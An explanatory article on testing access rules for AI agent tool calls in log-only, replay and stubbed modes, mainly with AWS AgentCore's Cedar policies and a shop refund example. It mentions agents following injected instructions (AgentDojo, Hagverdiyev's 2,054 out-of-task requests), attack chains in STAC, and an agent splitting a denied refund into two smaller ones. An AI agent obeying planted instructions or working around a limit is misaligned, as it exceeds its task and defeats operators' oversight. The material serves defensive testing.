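# Testing security rules for AI agents in monitor-only and simulation modes before enforcement

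## Rules for agent tool calls and the ways to run them without enforcing

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that look up an order, send an email, change a database record or pay out money. The model only produces text. The program around it runs the functions that the model requests and returns the results, and the model then chooses the next step. Organisations that deploy agents write rules about which tool calls may run. Each rule consists of a condition and a verdict for the calls that meet it. The software that evaluates the rules is called a policy engine. Product documentation usually calls a rule a policy, and sometimes a guardrail.

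A rule may contain a mistake, such as a limit set a dollar too low or a condition that matches requests its author didn't anticipate. Enforcing such a rule can stop a working agent from serving customers. Many products can therefore evaluate a rule and record the result without acting on it.

### One refund, and three places to intercept it

Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. A customer writes that a $500 coffee machine arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, and the model then requests a refund. The request is a tool call, a piece of structured data that names a function and supplies named arguments. Cut down to its essentials, it looks like this:

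```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "process_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 500 }
  }
}
```

The layout comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Under MCP, the agent's side sends the call to a tool server, which runs the function and returns a result or an error for the model to use.

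A developer can put the check into the agent's own code. Agent frameworks accept middleware, functions that run before or after each step. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses middleware to evaluate each tool call inside the agent's process before the tool runs. Siddique, who leads the work at Microsoft, says this takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. One of the toolkit's sample scenarios is a retail service desk with rules against refund fraud. The approach suits a team that builds its own agent, but anyone who can change the agent's code can also remove the check.

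Many organisations run an agent program that somebody else wrote. In these programs, the equivalent is a hook, which is a script or web address that the program contacts at a fixed point in its loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fires a hook named PreToolUse after the model has filled in a tool's parameters and before the program processes the call. According to Anthropic's reference, the script receives the tool's name and input and can return a decision. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists comparable points in Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI, and argues that they help security because the program fires the hook regardless of what led the model to request the call. A malicious instruction hidden in an email may therefore produce a refund request, but it cannot bypass the check.

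The third place is a gateway, a server between agents and their tools. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the version from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The gateway intercepts each request and the policy engine evaluates the rules, so a denied call never reaches the refund tool. Because the check sits outside the agent's code, one set of rules can cover many agents, whoever built them. The rule determines which parts of a request the gateway must read. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, the tool's name has been sent in an HTTP header, so a gateway can authorise calls by name without opening the message, according to Model Context Protocol's release post (2026). The refund amount normally stays in the message body, which the gateway must parse to apply a rule about amounts, unless the tool's author has marked that parameter to be copied into a header, as Model Context Protocol's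 *Tools* (2026) allows.

None of these positions covers everything, because a control evaluates only the actions that cross the point where it sits. Toyoda, Leung and U stress this in *guardscope* (2026), which counts 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. If the agent can run code that contacts the payment service directly, a gateway in front of the refund tool neither blocks nor logs that payment. Hooks also have gaps. Anthropic notes that a file the user mentions with an @ sign enters the prompt by default without any tool call, so no PreToolUse hook fires for it.

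### What a rule can test

The simplest rules test fixed conditions on the call's arguments or on the identity behind it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permissions. The rule is meant to let only a user named John process refunds, and only refunds of $500 or less. But it permits the call when the username is John and `context.input.amount < 500`, which excludes a refund of exactly $500. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, so John's $500 refund would fail. This kind of error is easy to miss even in a careful reading, and it turns up in real traffic.

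Cedar evaluates one request at a time. According to InfoQ (2026), identical requests therefore get identical answers, which helps auditors, but the language cannot describe a sequence of actions.

Much of what organisations want to forbid depends on the sequence of calls. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes an agent that reads database records and then updates a project item on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The agent's tasks authorise both actions and each call passes by itself, but the runtime denies the combination because it could send sensitive data to an outside service. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, one rule permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. Another requires the total transferred in five minutes to stay below 3,000, so two transfers of 1,000 pass but a third fails.

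Such history rules need a record of which calls belong together. MCP does not supply one because its current version has no protocol-level sessions. AWS's *Temporal policies* has the caller send a session identifier with every request. A caller who opens a new session starts a new count, a weakness that AWS points out.

For a general-purpose assistant, the right rule may depend on the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week. A rule fixed in advance must either permit the payment tool, which exposes the user's money to theft during unrelated tasks, or forbid it, which blocks legitimate refunds. The paper's engine uses a language model to write a rule for each task before the agent starts. In this example, the rule would permit a payment only to a sender, and for an amount, that appears in the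 transaction history the agent has read before paying.

The remaining kind of rule compares a classifier's score with a threshold. A classifier is a model that rates how likely a text is to belong to a category. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* shows a rule that forbids a call when a content filter rates the user's message as violent with a confidence above 0.7. Nobody can tell from the rule's text which calls it will deny. A customer asking for money the shop owes him might score above 0.7 if he writes that he could strangle the courier, and the only way to find out is to run the classifier on messages like his. AWS therefore recommends its logging mode for threshold rules in particular.

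One rule can combine all of these conditions. An AWS example permits a transfer only if the session's total over 24 hours stays under 60,000, a classifier finds no account numbers in the text, and the caller is not in a blocked group.

### Four verdicts, and the price of a wrong one

A verdict takes one of four forms: allow the call, deny it, ask a person, or modify the call and let it run. At the refund desk, a shop might allow a $40 refund, hold a $500 one for a supervisor, deny a refund on an order the agent never looked up, and strip a card number from the free-text note before the call runs. Products differ in the verdicts they support. Cedar returns only allow or deny. The runtime for tool-using agents described in *Agentao* (2026) can also prompt the user. Claude Code's hooks can return allow, deny, ask or "defer", and can also rewrite the input. When hooks disagree about a call, deny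 takes precedence over ask, and ask over allow.

A wrong denial does more harm here than in most software, because an agent makes calls in sequence and each one depends on the results of earlier ones. To settle the refund, the agent may have to find the customer, open the order, check the delivery record, read the returns terms, pay, and write a confirmation. If a rule wrongly denies the order lookup, the agent lacks the information it needs for the remaining steps. If, hypothetically, the rules wrongly denied one call in a hundred and the errors were independent, a task of 20 calls would meet at least one wrong denial about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real errors are rarely independent. For example, a limit that is a dollar too low wrongly denies every $500 refund and no others.

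When rules depend on call history, one wrong denial can cause others. AWS records a denied call as an error event, so a later rule that requires a successful response from that call never matches it. For example, if an agent must look up a balance before reading the transaction history, and read the history before making a transfer, wrongly denying the balance lookup also blocks the other two calls.

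A denial usually goes back to the agent and does not halt it, so whether the task fails depends on what the agent does next. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) returns an error that names the rule and the clause of the written policy behind it, so that the agent can re-plan. Tiffany and colleagues also return denials to the agent, arguing that sending each one to the user would shift the work of enforcement onto a human. But an agent that learns of a limit just below $500 might re-plan by issuing two refunds of $250. The Cedar rule above would allow both, so the customer would still get the money, which the rule's author presumably did not intend.

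Enforcement need not lower task success much. Across four models, Tiffany and colleagues report task success within a few percent of an unconstrained agent's. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that enforcement can even raise success on a benchmark, because the blocked calls would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible to recover. These are averages over benchmark tasks, though, and a shop that mistypes one limit could see a much larger drop.

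### Running a rule without enforcing it

Enforcing a rule means applying the engine's decision, so that a denied call does not run. In monitor-only mode, the engine evaluates the rule on live calls and logs the verdict, but the verdict does not affect whether the call runs. AWS puts the purpose as a question, "What would this policy do to my traffic if it was applied?" The log would show John's $500 refund as a would-be block, a call that ran but that the rule would have denied, and the customer would already have the money. The practice is older than agents. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs violations without blocking them. Browsers accept content security policies in a report-only form, and internet domain owners can use an email-authentication policy to request only reports from receiving servers.

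*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a false alarm caught in shadow mode, although the check looked for fabricated content and did not govern tool calls. On its first production run, a detector of repeated boilerplate fired on a star-rating field that roughly ten sources legitimately shared. In enforcing mode, the same false alarm would have recurred every day. A change to the rule fixed the problem that same day, and the check did not fire during the 26-day trial that followed.

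A call can go through even when a rule is not in monitor-only mode. The Microsoft toolkit that Siddique describes has a log-only setting and a "soft-block", which lets the action proceed but lowers the agent's trust score and fires an alert. A soft-block is not monitor-only, because a monitor-only verdict by definition has no consequences for the agent.

A team can also test a rule outside live traffic. In a replay, the team evaluates the rule on recorded tool calls without running the agent or its tools. In a stubbed run, an agent works on a test task, but its tools return placeholder results instead of acting.

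| Mode | Is the agent live? | Do the tools act? | Does a denial reach the agent? | What a team can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor-only | Yes, on real work | Yes | No | Would-be blocks in current traffic |
| Replay | No | No | No | Verdicts of a draft rule on past calls, and differences between versions of the rule |
| Stubbed run | Yes, on test tasks | No, they return placeholders | Yes, if the test applies the verdicts | How the agent reacts to a denial, and whether it finds another route |

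Each of the three modes has a drawback. A fraud rule in monitor-only mode lets the fraudulent refund go out. Replay risks no money and can be repeated after every redraft of the rule, but it cannot show how the agent would respond to a denial. Only the stubbed run lets the agent respond to one, but its test tasks are invented and its tool results may not resemble real ones.

A product's name for a mode doesn't reliably show which row of this table the mode belongs in. "Dry run" can mean monitor-only mode in one product and a stubbed run in another, and vendors use "simulation" just as loosely. "Mock" also has conflicting meanings. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a mock replay runs a live model on recorded tool outputs and makes no live calls to outside systems, which amounts to a stubbed run with realistic stubs. In *NovaFabric* (2026), the "mocked" mode takes the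 model's responses from the recording but still sends the tool calls to the live environment. Anyone who ran the refund agent in that mode and expected placeholders could pay the customer twice, unless the system's separate limits on calls that change things stopped the second payment.

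## Evaluating a rule on live calls without acting on the result

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS product behind the Cedar examples above, is useful for examining monitor-only mode in detail because AWS documents both the order of evaluation and the counters it produces. The product left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS calls monitor-only mode `LOG_ONLY` and a rule in force `ACTIVE`.

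### From the tool call to the log

When the refund agent asks to pay a customer, the gateway receives the tool call and a token that identifies the caller. AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how the gateway turns the call and token into a request that Cedar can evaluate. The caller becomes the "principal", the tool's name becomes the "action" and the gateway itself is the "resource". The arguments go into the "context", where a rule can read the refund amount as `context.input.amount`. Details from the token, such as a username or a role, become tags on the principal.

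Every Cedar rule is either a permit or a forbid. The engine finds the rules that match the request and combines them in a fixed order, which AWS sets out as follows:

1. If any forbid matches, the decision is deny.
2. If no forbid matches and at least one permit does, the decision is allow.
3. If no rule matches at all, the decision is deny.

Step 1 is called forbid-wins, and step 3 is called default-deny. An exception in a forbid rule doesn't grant permission. For example, a rule that forbids large refunds unless the caller is a supervisor doesn't apply to supervisors, but they still need a separate permit rule to issue any refund.

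Log-only rules don't change these steps. According to AWS, the engine evaluates enforced and log-only rules side by side on the same request, but only the enforced rules affect the decision. The engine returns that decision to the gateway, which allows or blocks the call. The log-only results go to traces, which record step by step how the system handled each request, and to metrics in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. AWS guarantees that a log-only rule does not change the decision on any request.

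The results take some care to find. Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tested the preview version with a refund limit of $1,000. With the whole engine in log-only mode, a test script requested refunds of $500 and $2,000, and both went through. The gateway's application logs looked the same for both calls, each reporting a successfully processed request. Only the trace showed that the engine had decided to deny the $2,000 refund. The reason was listed as "no determining policies", which means that the permit rule did not cover a refund that large and no other rule matched, so the decision was deny by default.

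An engineer who looks for the rule behind such a denial will find an empty list. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability*, a proposal for agent traffic on Kubernetes (an open-source system for running software across many machines), would have the software record each of these denials in a trace entry named "default-deny".

Kanno also had to turn on tracing at the gateway before any of this appeared, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* describes a one-time CloudWatch setup for viewing the data. A team that skips the setup sees an empty screen and could easily mistake it for a rule with no matches.

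### One switch on the engine and another on each rule

Kanno's test used the switch that covers the whole engine. AgentCore has another switch on each rule, and confusingly both have a setting called `LOG_ONLY`. The engine's switch sits in the gateway's configuration beside the engine's identifier, as AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* shows, and its other setting is `ENFORCE`. The rule's switch is part of the rule. There are four combinations:

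| Engine | Rule | What happens to a call that the rule would deny |
|---|---|---|
| `ENFORCE` | `ACTIVE` | The gateway stops it |
| `ENFORCE` | `LOG_ONLY` | The engine logs the rule's result, and the call runs unless the enforced rules deny it |
| `LOG_ONLY` | `ACTIVE` | The engine decides to deny it, but the gateway only records the decision and the call runs |
| `LOG_ONLY` | `LOG_ONLY` | The engine logs the rule's result apart from its decision, and the call runs |

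While the engine is set to `LOG_ONLY`, no rule can stop a call, whatever the rule's own setting. The combinations in the last two rows therefore affect the agent in the same way. Their logs differ because only an `ACTIVE` rule contributes to the decision that the engine records.

AWS recommends using the rule's switch to try out a new rule in production, and the engine's switch to watch a whole set of rules before enforcing any of them. If a shop sets the engine to `LOG_ONLY` to test one new fraud rule, it also stops enforcing every rule that already protects the refund tool.

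The opposite mistake is to attach a new engine to the gateway, mark every rule `LOG_ONLY`, and leave the engine on `ENFORCE`, which is the default. The engine then has no enforced permit, so step 3 denies every call. AWS warns in its security blog that attaching a policy engine blocks every call until a rule permits it. Jinno (2026) dealt with a similar case in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. The test began with a single rule forbidding violent text, but the engine would have denied harmless messages too, so Jinno added a second rule that permitted everything.

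The two switches also differ in scope. One engine can serve several gateways, and each gateway has its own engine setting, so the same rules could in principle run in log-only mode at a test gateway and be enforced at the production one. A rule's own setting applies wherever the rule does. That setting is recorded in the `enforcementMode` field, not the `status` field, which in AWS's sample listing shows `ACTIVE` even for a log-only rule.

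### Matches and decision flips

A rule matches a request when the request meets the rule's conditions. The match is also a decision flip if enforcing the rule would have changed the engine's overall decision on that request. In AgentCore, the `LogOnlyMatches` metric counts the requests that a log-only rule matched, both for each rule and for all log-only rules on the engine together. `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed.

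An example with five refunds shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the shop enforces a single rule, which permits refunds under $1,000, and receives requests for $50, $150, $300, $800 and $1,200. The engine allows the first four and denies the last by default. The shop now wants to lower its limit to $200, so two people each draft a log-only rule. One writes a ban on refunds of $200 or more, and the other writes a narrower permit for refunds under $200.

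| Refund | Decision now | Ban on $200 or more | Permit under $200 | Decision if the narrow permit replaced the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Allow | No match | Match, no flip | Allow |
| $150 | Allow | No match | Match, no flip | Allow |
| $300 | Allow | Match, flip | No match | Deny |
| $800 | Allow | Match, flip | No match | Deny |
| $1,200 | Deny | Match, no flip | No match | Deny |

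The ban matches three requests but would change the decision on only two, because the engine already denies the $1,200 refund. Using the match count to predict how many more refunds the ban would block would overstate its effect by 50%.

The narrow permit matches two requests and flips none. AWS calls the flip count "the key promotion signal" and says that a sustained zero means promoting the rule "will not block current traffic". That is true here because the old permit would still allow everything under $1,000, so enforcing the narrow one would change nothing. To lower the limit, the shop must also delete the old permit, and the $300 and $800 refunds will then start to fail. Zero flips is evidence that a team can safely add a rule, but the count doesn't measure the effect of removing another one.

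The shop could instead enforce the narrow permit and move the old one to log-only mode. The counter would then include the two lost refunds, because the old permit would have changed each denial to an allowance. But the shop would already have refused both customers.

Testing the ban measures the new limit better. Alongside the old permit, the ban produces the same five decisions as the narrow permit would on its own, so its two flips are the two refunds that the lower limit would stop. This works only if no other rule permits large refunds. If another rule let supervisors issue larger refunds, the ban would override that rule too, and its flip count would be too high.

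The same problem can occur with rules about call history, which AgentCore expresses in Dogwood, AWS's open-source extension of Cedar. The earlier example, in which a transfer must follow a balance lookup, is a permit in the code in AWS's authoring guide, although it reads like a restriction. If a team tests it in log-only mode alongside an ordinary permit for transfers, it will never change a decision, even when the agent skips the lookup every time.

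### Which way a decision flips

A flip count also needs to show the direction of each flip. Under Cedar's three steps, adding a forbid can only turn an allowed call into a denied one, and adding a permit can only do the reverse. Suppose the shop tests a permit for refunds under $1,500. On the same five requests, it produces one flip, because the engine would now allow the $1,200 refund. A dashboard that shows only "1 flip" doesn't show whether a customer would lose a refund or the shop would pay out another $1,200.

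AWS's guide says a log-only rule that matches often and flips decisions "would have blocked your traffic". This is true of a forbid rule, but a permit rule that flips decisions would have allowed calls that were denied. In AgentCore, the rule's type shows the direction of its flips, but a combined total across several rules loses that information. The team should therefore keep separate totals for calls it would newly block and calls it would newly allow.

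A rule can produce zero flips for more than one reason, and the match count helps to separate them. If the rule matched many calls with no flips, it leads to the same decisions the engine already makes. If it matched no calls, the traffic may not have included the case it was written for, or the rule may be broken.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which a faulty rule would look harmless. A rule caps total transfers at $5,000, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same moment. If the rule adds up the responses to earlier transfers, it allows all three because none has finished. If it adds up the requests, it denies the third. In log-only mode, the version that adds up requests would record a flip and the faulty version would record none, so a team that preferred the version with fewer flips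 would choose the faulty one.

Cedar's formal analysis tools can catch some errors before any traffic arrives, such as a condition that no request can satisfy. InfoQ reports that they do not work on Dogwood's history conditions, so a team depends more on tests with live or recorded calls.

### Testing several rules at once

AgentCore compares each log-only rule with the enforced rules alone, so it can count the same call under several overlapping log-only rules. Say the shop tests a second ban, on refunds of $500 or more, alongside the ban on $200 or more. The $200 ban flips the $300 and $800 refunds, and the $500 ban also flips the $800 refund. The counts add up to three, but enforcing both bans would block only two refunds. To get the right number, the team has to use the traces to count each request once if any log-only rule would have flipped it.

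Rules can also cancel each other out. When the permit for refunds under $1,500 is tested separately, the log shows the $1,200 refund changing from deny to allow. If the shop enforced both that permit and the ban on refunds of $200 or more, the $1,200 refund would stay denied, because it matches both rules and a forbid overrides a permit. If the shop enforced only the permit at first, the refund would go out, and the ban's count on the same five requests would rise from two to three.

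For rules that look only at the current call, if adding a group of rules changes a decision, at least one rule in the group would have changed it alone. If the group turns an allowed call into a denied one, at least one new forbid matches the call, and that forbid would deny it by itself. If the group turns a denied call into an allowed one, no forbid matches and at least one new permit does, and that permit would allow the call by itself. So if every rule on trial shows zero flips, and the evaluations were complete, enforcing them all together would change nothing on that traffic.

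The argument doesn't extend to rules that depend on earlier calls, because denying one call changes the history used to evaluate later ones. It doesn't cover deleting rules either. If two old permits both allow a refund, removing either one alone doesn't affect the refund, but removing both blocks it.

The engine's own switch tests rules in combination. With the engine on `LOG_ONLY` and the rules on `ACTIVE`, the engine works out the full decision from all of them, and the gateway records it without acting on it. The shop could delete the old permit, make the narrow one `ACTIVE`, and see denials for $300 and $800 in the traces while both customers still got their money. However, the gateway enforces no rules during the test. That is acceptable if it has never enforced any, but much less so if existing rules hold back fraud. A gateway can have only one engine, so the shop can't attach a second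 one to compare the two sets of rules on the same traffic.

AWS has since built AWS Greenlight, a service in preview that checks a proposed change before anyone deploys it. It shows which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block and flags conflicting rules, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Because it uses recorded calls and logical analysis, it is closer to replay than to monitor-only mode.

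### Gaps in the record

Sometimes the engine fails to finish evaluating the log-only rules on a request. The enforced decision is unaffected, but matches and flips may be missing from the log. AgentCore reports these cases in a third metric, `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`, and AWS suggests setting an alarm in case they persist. The metric belongs next to any flip count. If the log shows no flips for a rule over 10,000 calls, but evaluation was incomplete on 200 of them, the team can rule out flips only on the other 9,800.

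The missing 200 may be the ones that matter, because an engine that enforces a rule still has to do something when it can't evaluate the rule. Jinno ran into this with a rule that forbade violent messages to two language models, one hosted by Amazon and one by Microsoft. The engine accepted the rule, and it worked for the Amazon model. But every request to the Microsoft model, even a harmless one, failed with an error about a missing attribute. Writing a separate rule for each model solved the problem.

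Jinno had enforced the rule from the start. If the same fault in a log-only rule counts as an incomplete evaluation, the flip counter could stay at zero for a rule that would deny every call once enforced. It makes sense to check some incomplete evaluations individually before relying on a count of zero.

Two other limits are less serious. First, AgentCore caps the lists of rules that matched and rules that would change the decision at 1,000 entries per request, and AWS tells customers with very many log-only rules to use the metrics for complete totals. AWS's overview lists a maximum of 1,000 rules per engine, so few customers will reach the cap unless AWS has raised that number. Second, a change to a rule takes a few seconds to reach the engine. The old version may still evaluate some calls during that time, so a team comparing two versions should exclude those seconds from its count.

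### What a log-only rule costs

A log-only rule doesn't change decisions, but it can still take time and money. When AWS launched the product, it promised checks "in milliseconds", in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore tools-up for agentic AI software development*, but this was before it added classifier rules in June 2026. A classifier rule needs a call to another service before the engine can evaluate it, whereas a fixed limit on refunds needs only a comparison of two numbers.

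The other service may belong to another company. Check Point, a security firm, now supplies detectors for AgentCore. According to IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), Check Point returns detection results and AgentCore applies the customer's rule to them. During a log-only trial, a shop would presumably already be sending its customers' messages to the outside detector, so it should settle any privacy questions before the trial starts.

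AWS says that the gateway evaluates all rules, including log-only ones, before it returns the tool's response, so an agent may have to wait for a classifier whose verdict has no effect. The guarantee that a log-only rule changes nothing applies only to the decision. History rules can also be slow, because the time they take can grow with the length of the event log, as InfoQ notes. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) states that AWS charges for policy evaluations by usage, so a classifier that reads every message for several weeks may add noticeably to the bill.

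Some of the delay appears only under enforcement. Besides permit and forbid, AgentCore has a rule type called `suppressOutput`, which withholds a response after the action has finished, for instance because it contains an email address. Jinno tested it on a language model that normally delivers its answer piece by piece. The gateway held the answer for about ten seconds, until it was complete, and then released it in a fifth of a second. The gateway kept doing this even after Jinno deleted the rule. Switching the engine to `LOG_ONLY` restored normal delivery, which suggests that a trial in that mode would not have revealed the pause.

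Output rules don't fit the idea of a would-be block either, because they run after the tool does. An output rule on the refund tool could hide the confirmation from the agent, but the customer would already have the money, and the agent might try to pay again.

A classifier rule can give different results for the same message. Jinno sent the same violent sentence in Japanese to one model four times, and the engine blocked it three times. Jinno attributes this to the score, which varies slightly from run to run and was close to the threshold of 0.2. For messages that score near the threshold, the decision logged during monitoring may differ from the one made under enforcement.

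### Rules that require a person's approval

Many shops would rather have a supervisor review large refunds than ban them. Cedar has no "ask" verdict, so AgentCore handles approval through call history. A Dogwood rule can forbid refunds of $500 or more unless the session contains a supervisor's approval from the past hour. The rule only checks for the approval, since such rules do not call tools or direct the agent, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a republished AWS post. The shop has to build the step that contacts the supervisor and records the answer in the session's history.

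AWS allows history rules to run in log-only mode like any others. Suppose a shop where agents have never needed approval uses this mode to test a rule that requires a supervisor to approve refunds of $500 or more. An agent requests an $800 refund, the engine finds no approval in the history, and the log records a decision flip. The refund still goes out, and nobody asks the supervisor about it. Every refund of $500 or more will therefore produce the same entry, whether she would have approved or refused it.

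Products with a real "ask" verdict have the same problem, because in monitor-only mode the log can record that the rule would have asked a person, but the call proceeds without an answer. Counting these calls as either blocked or allowed is a mistake. If the rule would have asked about 60 refunds in a week, the number of refusals could be anything from 0 to 60.

The log gives a fair idea of the workload. At five minutes each, 60 requests would take five hours of a supervisor's week, and the timestamps show how many would arrive at night, when no supervisor is on duty. The log cannot show how long customers would wait for an answer, or whether a supervisor with 60 requests to clear would start approving them without reading them.

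The shop can roughly estimate how often the supervisor would refuse a refund by showing her a sample of the logged refunds and asking what she would have decided. Her answers may not match the decisions she would have made at the time, because she would be reviewing the refunds after the money was paid out and with no customer waiting.

Log-only mode works much better once the approval step exists. If agents already ask for approval of large refunds and the answers enter the session's history, refunds that a supervisor approved no longer produce flips. The remaining flips are refunds that an agent paid without approval, which are the calls the rule is meant to stop. For this kind of rule, it is worth building the approval step before starting the log-only trial.

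## Replaying recorded tool calls against a draft rule

A log-only trial tests a rule only on the calls that agents make during the trial. If a shop pays ten refunds a week of $500 or more, the trial would need ten weeks to cover a hundred of them, and each change to the rule would restart the count. Replay removes the wait because the team tests the draft rule on calls that its agents made weeks or months ago.

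### From a log to a table of verdicts

A replay has four steps:

1. The team exports past tool calls from its logs, in their original order and with the tools' results.
2. It maps each record onto the fields that the rule reads. A Cedar rule that reads `context.input.amount` in dollars needs a conversion if the log holds a field called `total` in cents.
3. The policy engine evaluates the rule on each call, using only information that existed before the call ran.
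4. The team compares the verdicts with labels, which are people's judgements of whether each call should have run, or with the verdicts of the rule's previous version.

Suppose the refund desk recorded these five calls before it had any refund rule:

```json
{"time":"10:02:11","session":"s1","tool":"get_order","args":{"order_id":"A-1042"},"result":"found"}
{"time":"10:02:19","session":"s1","tool":"process_refund","args":{"order_id":"A-1042","amount":500},"result":"paid"}
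{"time":"10:07:40","session":"s2","tool":"process_refund","args":{"order_id":"A-1077","amount":120},"result":"paid"}
{"time":"10:15:02","session":"s3","tool":"get_order","args":{"order_id":"A-1090"},"result":"found"}
{"time":"10:15:10","session":"s3","tool":"process_refund","args":{"order_id":"A-1090","amount":640},"result":"paid"}
```

The shop wants to allow refunds of up to $500 on orders that the agent has looked up. It replays three versions of the rule on the three refunds:

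| Refund | Label | Under $500 | Up to $500 | Up to $500, order looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500, order looked up | Allow | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| $120, no lookup | Deny | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| $640, order looked up | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Each edit changes one verdict. The team can see which verdicts changed without any labels, so a reviewer knows which calls to read. If 40 verdicts change among 10,000 calls, she reads those 40. She still has to judge them, because a changed verdict may be a correction or a new mistake.

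An incomplete export can produce wrong verdicts. If the team exported only the `process_refund` calls, the lookups would be missing and the last version of the rule would deny all three refunds. An export that starts at midnight causes the same problem for sessions already under way, because it omits their earlier lookups. In ai-tool-guard's *Simulation & Testing*, a recorded call consists of a tool name, its arguments and optional details about the user. That is enough to test a fixed limit, but a rule that depends on earlier calls also needs each call's session, time and result.

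A replay can also give the engine information it wouldn't have in live use. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests a guard that reviews 1,709 recorded calls together with their outputs, which suits an audit of finished runs. But a rule that must approve or block a refund before it goes out can't use the refund's result, so a replay that supplied the result would make the rule look more accurate than it could be in service.

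### What identical calls make possible

If two versions of a rule run in log-only mode in different weeks, they are tested on different customers. Running the agent again under each version doesn't solve this because, as Hagverdiyev (2026) points out in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, one version may receive a request to delete a file and the other a request to read it. Part of any difference in their results then comes from the model.

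Hagverdiyev therefore sampled each request once and submitted it unchanged under four access-control settings, resetting the data every time. This does more than replay the calls, because a test service executed those that the settings allowed. After reading planted instructions, the models made 2,054 requests outside the user's task. Under the setting with a broad credential, 1,649 of them ran and 405 failed for other reasons. The other three settings limited the agent to its task, and they stopped all 2,054 without blocking any permitted request. Since the requests were the same, the settings account for the difference.

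Recorded calls also make good regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Once the shop has fixed the $500 mistake, it can save that refund with the expected verdict "allow" and replay it whenever someone edits the rules. The ai-tool-guard documentation suggests including such tests in the automated checks that run before software goes live.

A rule redrafted until it makes no mistakes on one recording may fit those calls and little else. *AgentPolicyForge* faced a similar problem. It adapted its evaluation to one half of the recordings, applied it unchanged to the other half, and warns that the combined results don't represent entirely unseen data. A team could likewise draft a rule on August's calls and keep September's for a single final test.

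No agent reacts to the verdicts in a replay, so a denial also makes every later call in that session doubtful. When the last version of the refund rule denies the $120 refund, a live agent might look up the order, try again and pay the customer ten seconds later. Hagverdiyev let the models respond to denials but left those responses out of the comparison, because a model that has read a denial is no longer in the same situation as one that hasn't.

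### Five approval rules on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose rules by replaying recordings that other researchers had made for other purposes. Most of the recordings came from two security benchmarks. AgentDojo gives an agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill. In the attacked runs, it also plants a malicious instruction in the data the agent reads. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step.

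The researchers wrote five rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one class of action. The classes are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. They wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on earlier events and elapsed time, and evaluated them on STAC with an existing engine called MonPoly. A deletion breaks the rule if it meets this condition:

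```
destructive(a) AND NOT (ONCE approved(a))
```

`ONCE` means "at some earlier point in the run". One STAC chain consists of `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The mapping drops the first two calls, which only read data, and treats `confirm_for_deletion` as an approval and `delete` as a destructive action. The rule doesn't fire, because a tool with "confirm" in its name satisfies it whether or not a person agreed to anything. Every chain in STAC is an attack, so this is a miss.

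Across STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of 483 chains, or 71.8%. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't show how often the rules would fire on legitimate work. AgentDojo can. There, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.0 to 37.8%). The four groups of tasks in AgentDojo gave very different results:

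| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

A rule that fires on transfers catches nearly every attack on a banking agent, but it also flags most of the benign tasks, because moving money is the agent's normal work. Banking accounts for 19 of the 36 flagged benign runs. The travel tasks involve few payments or messages, and the rules rarely fire there.

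The detection rate for banking probably overstates how well the rules detect attacks. A run counts as flagged if any rule fires anywhere in it, and an attacked run usually contains the user's own task as well as the attacker's. If a rule fires only when the agent pays the user's rent, the attacked run still counts as detected.

These AgentDojo figures come from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is several generations old. Newer models would make different calls, and presumably fewer of the attacks would succeed against them. Across the 22 models for which AgentDojo supplies undefended runs, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs.

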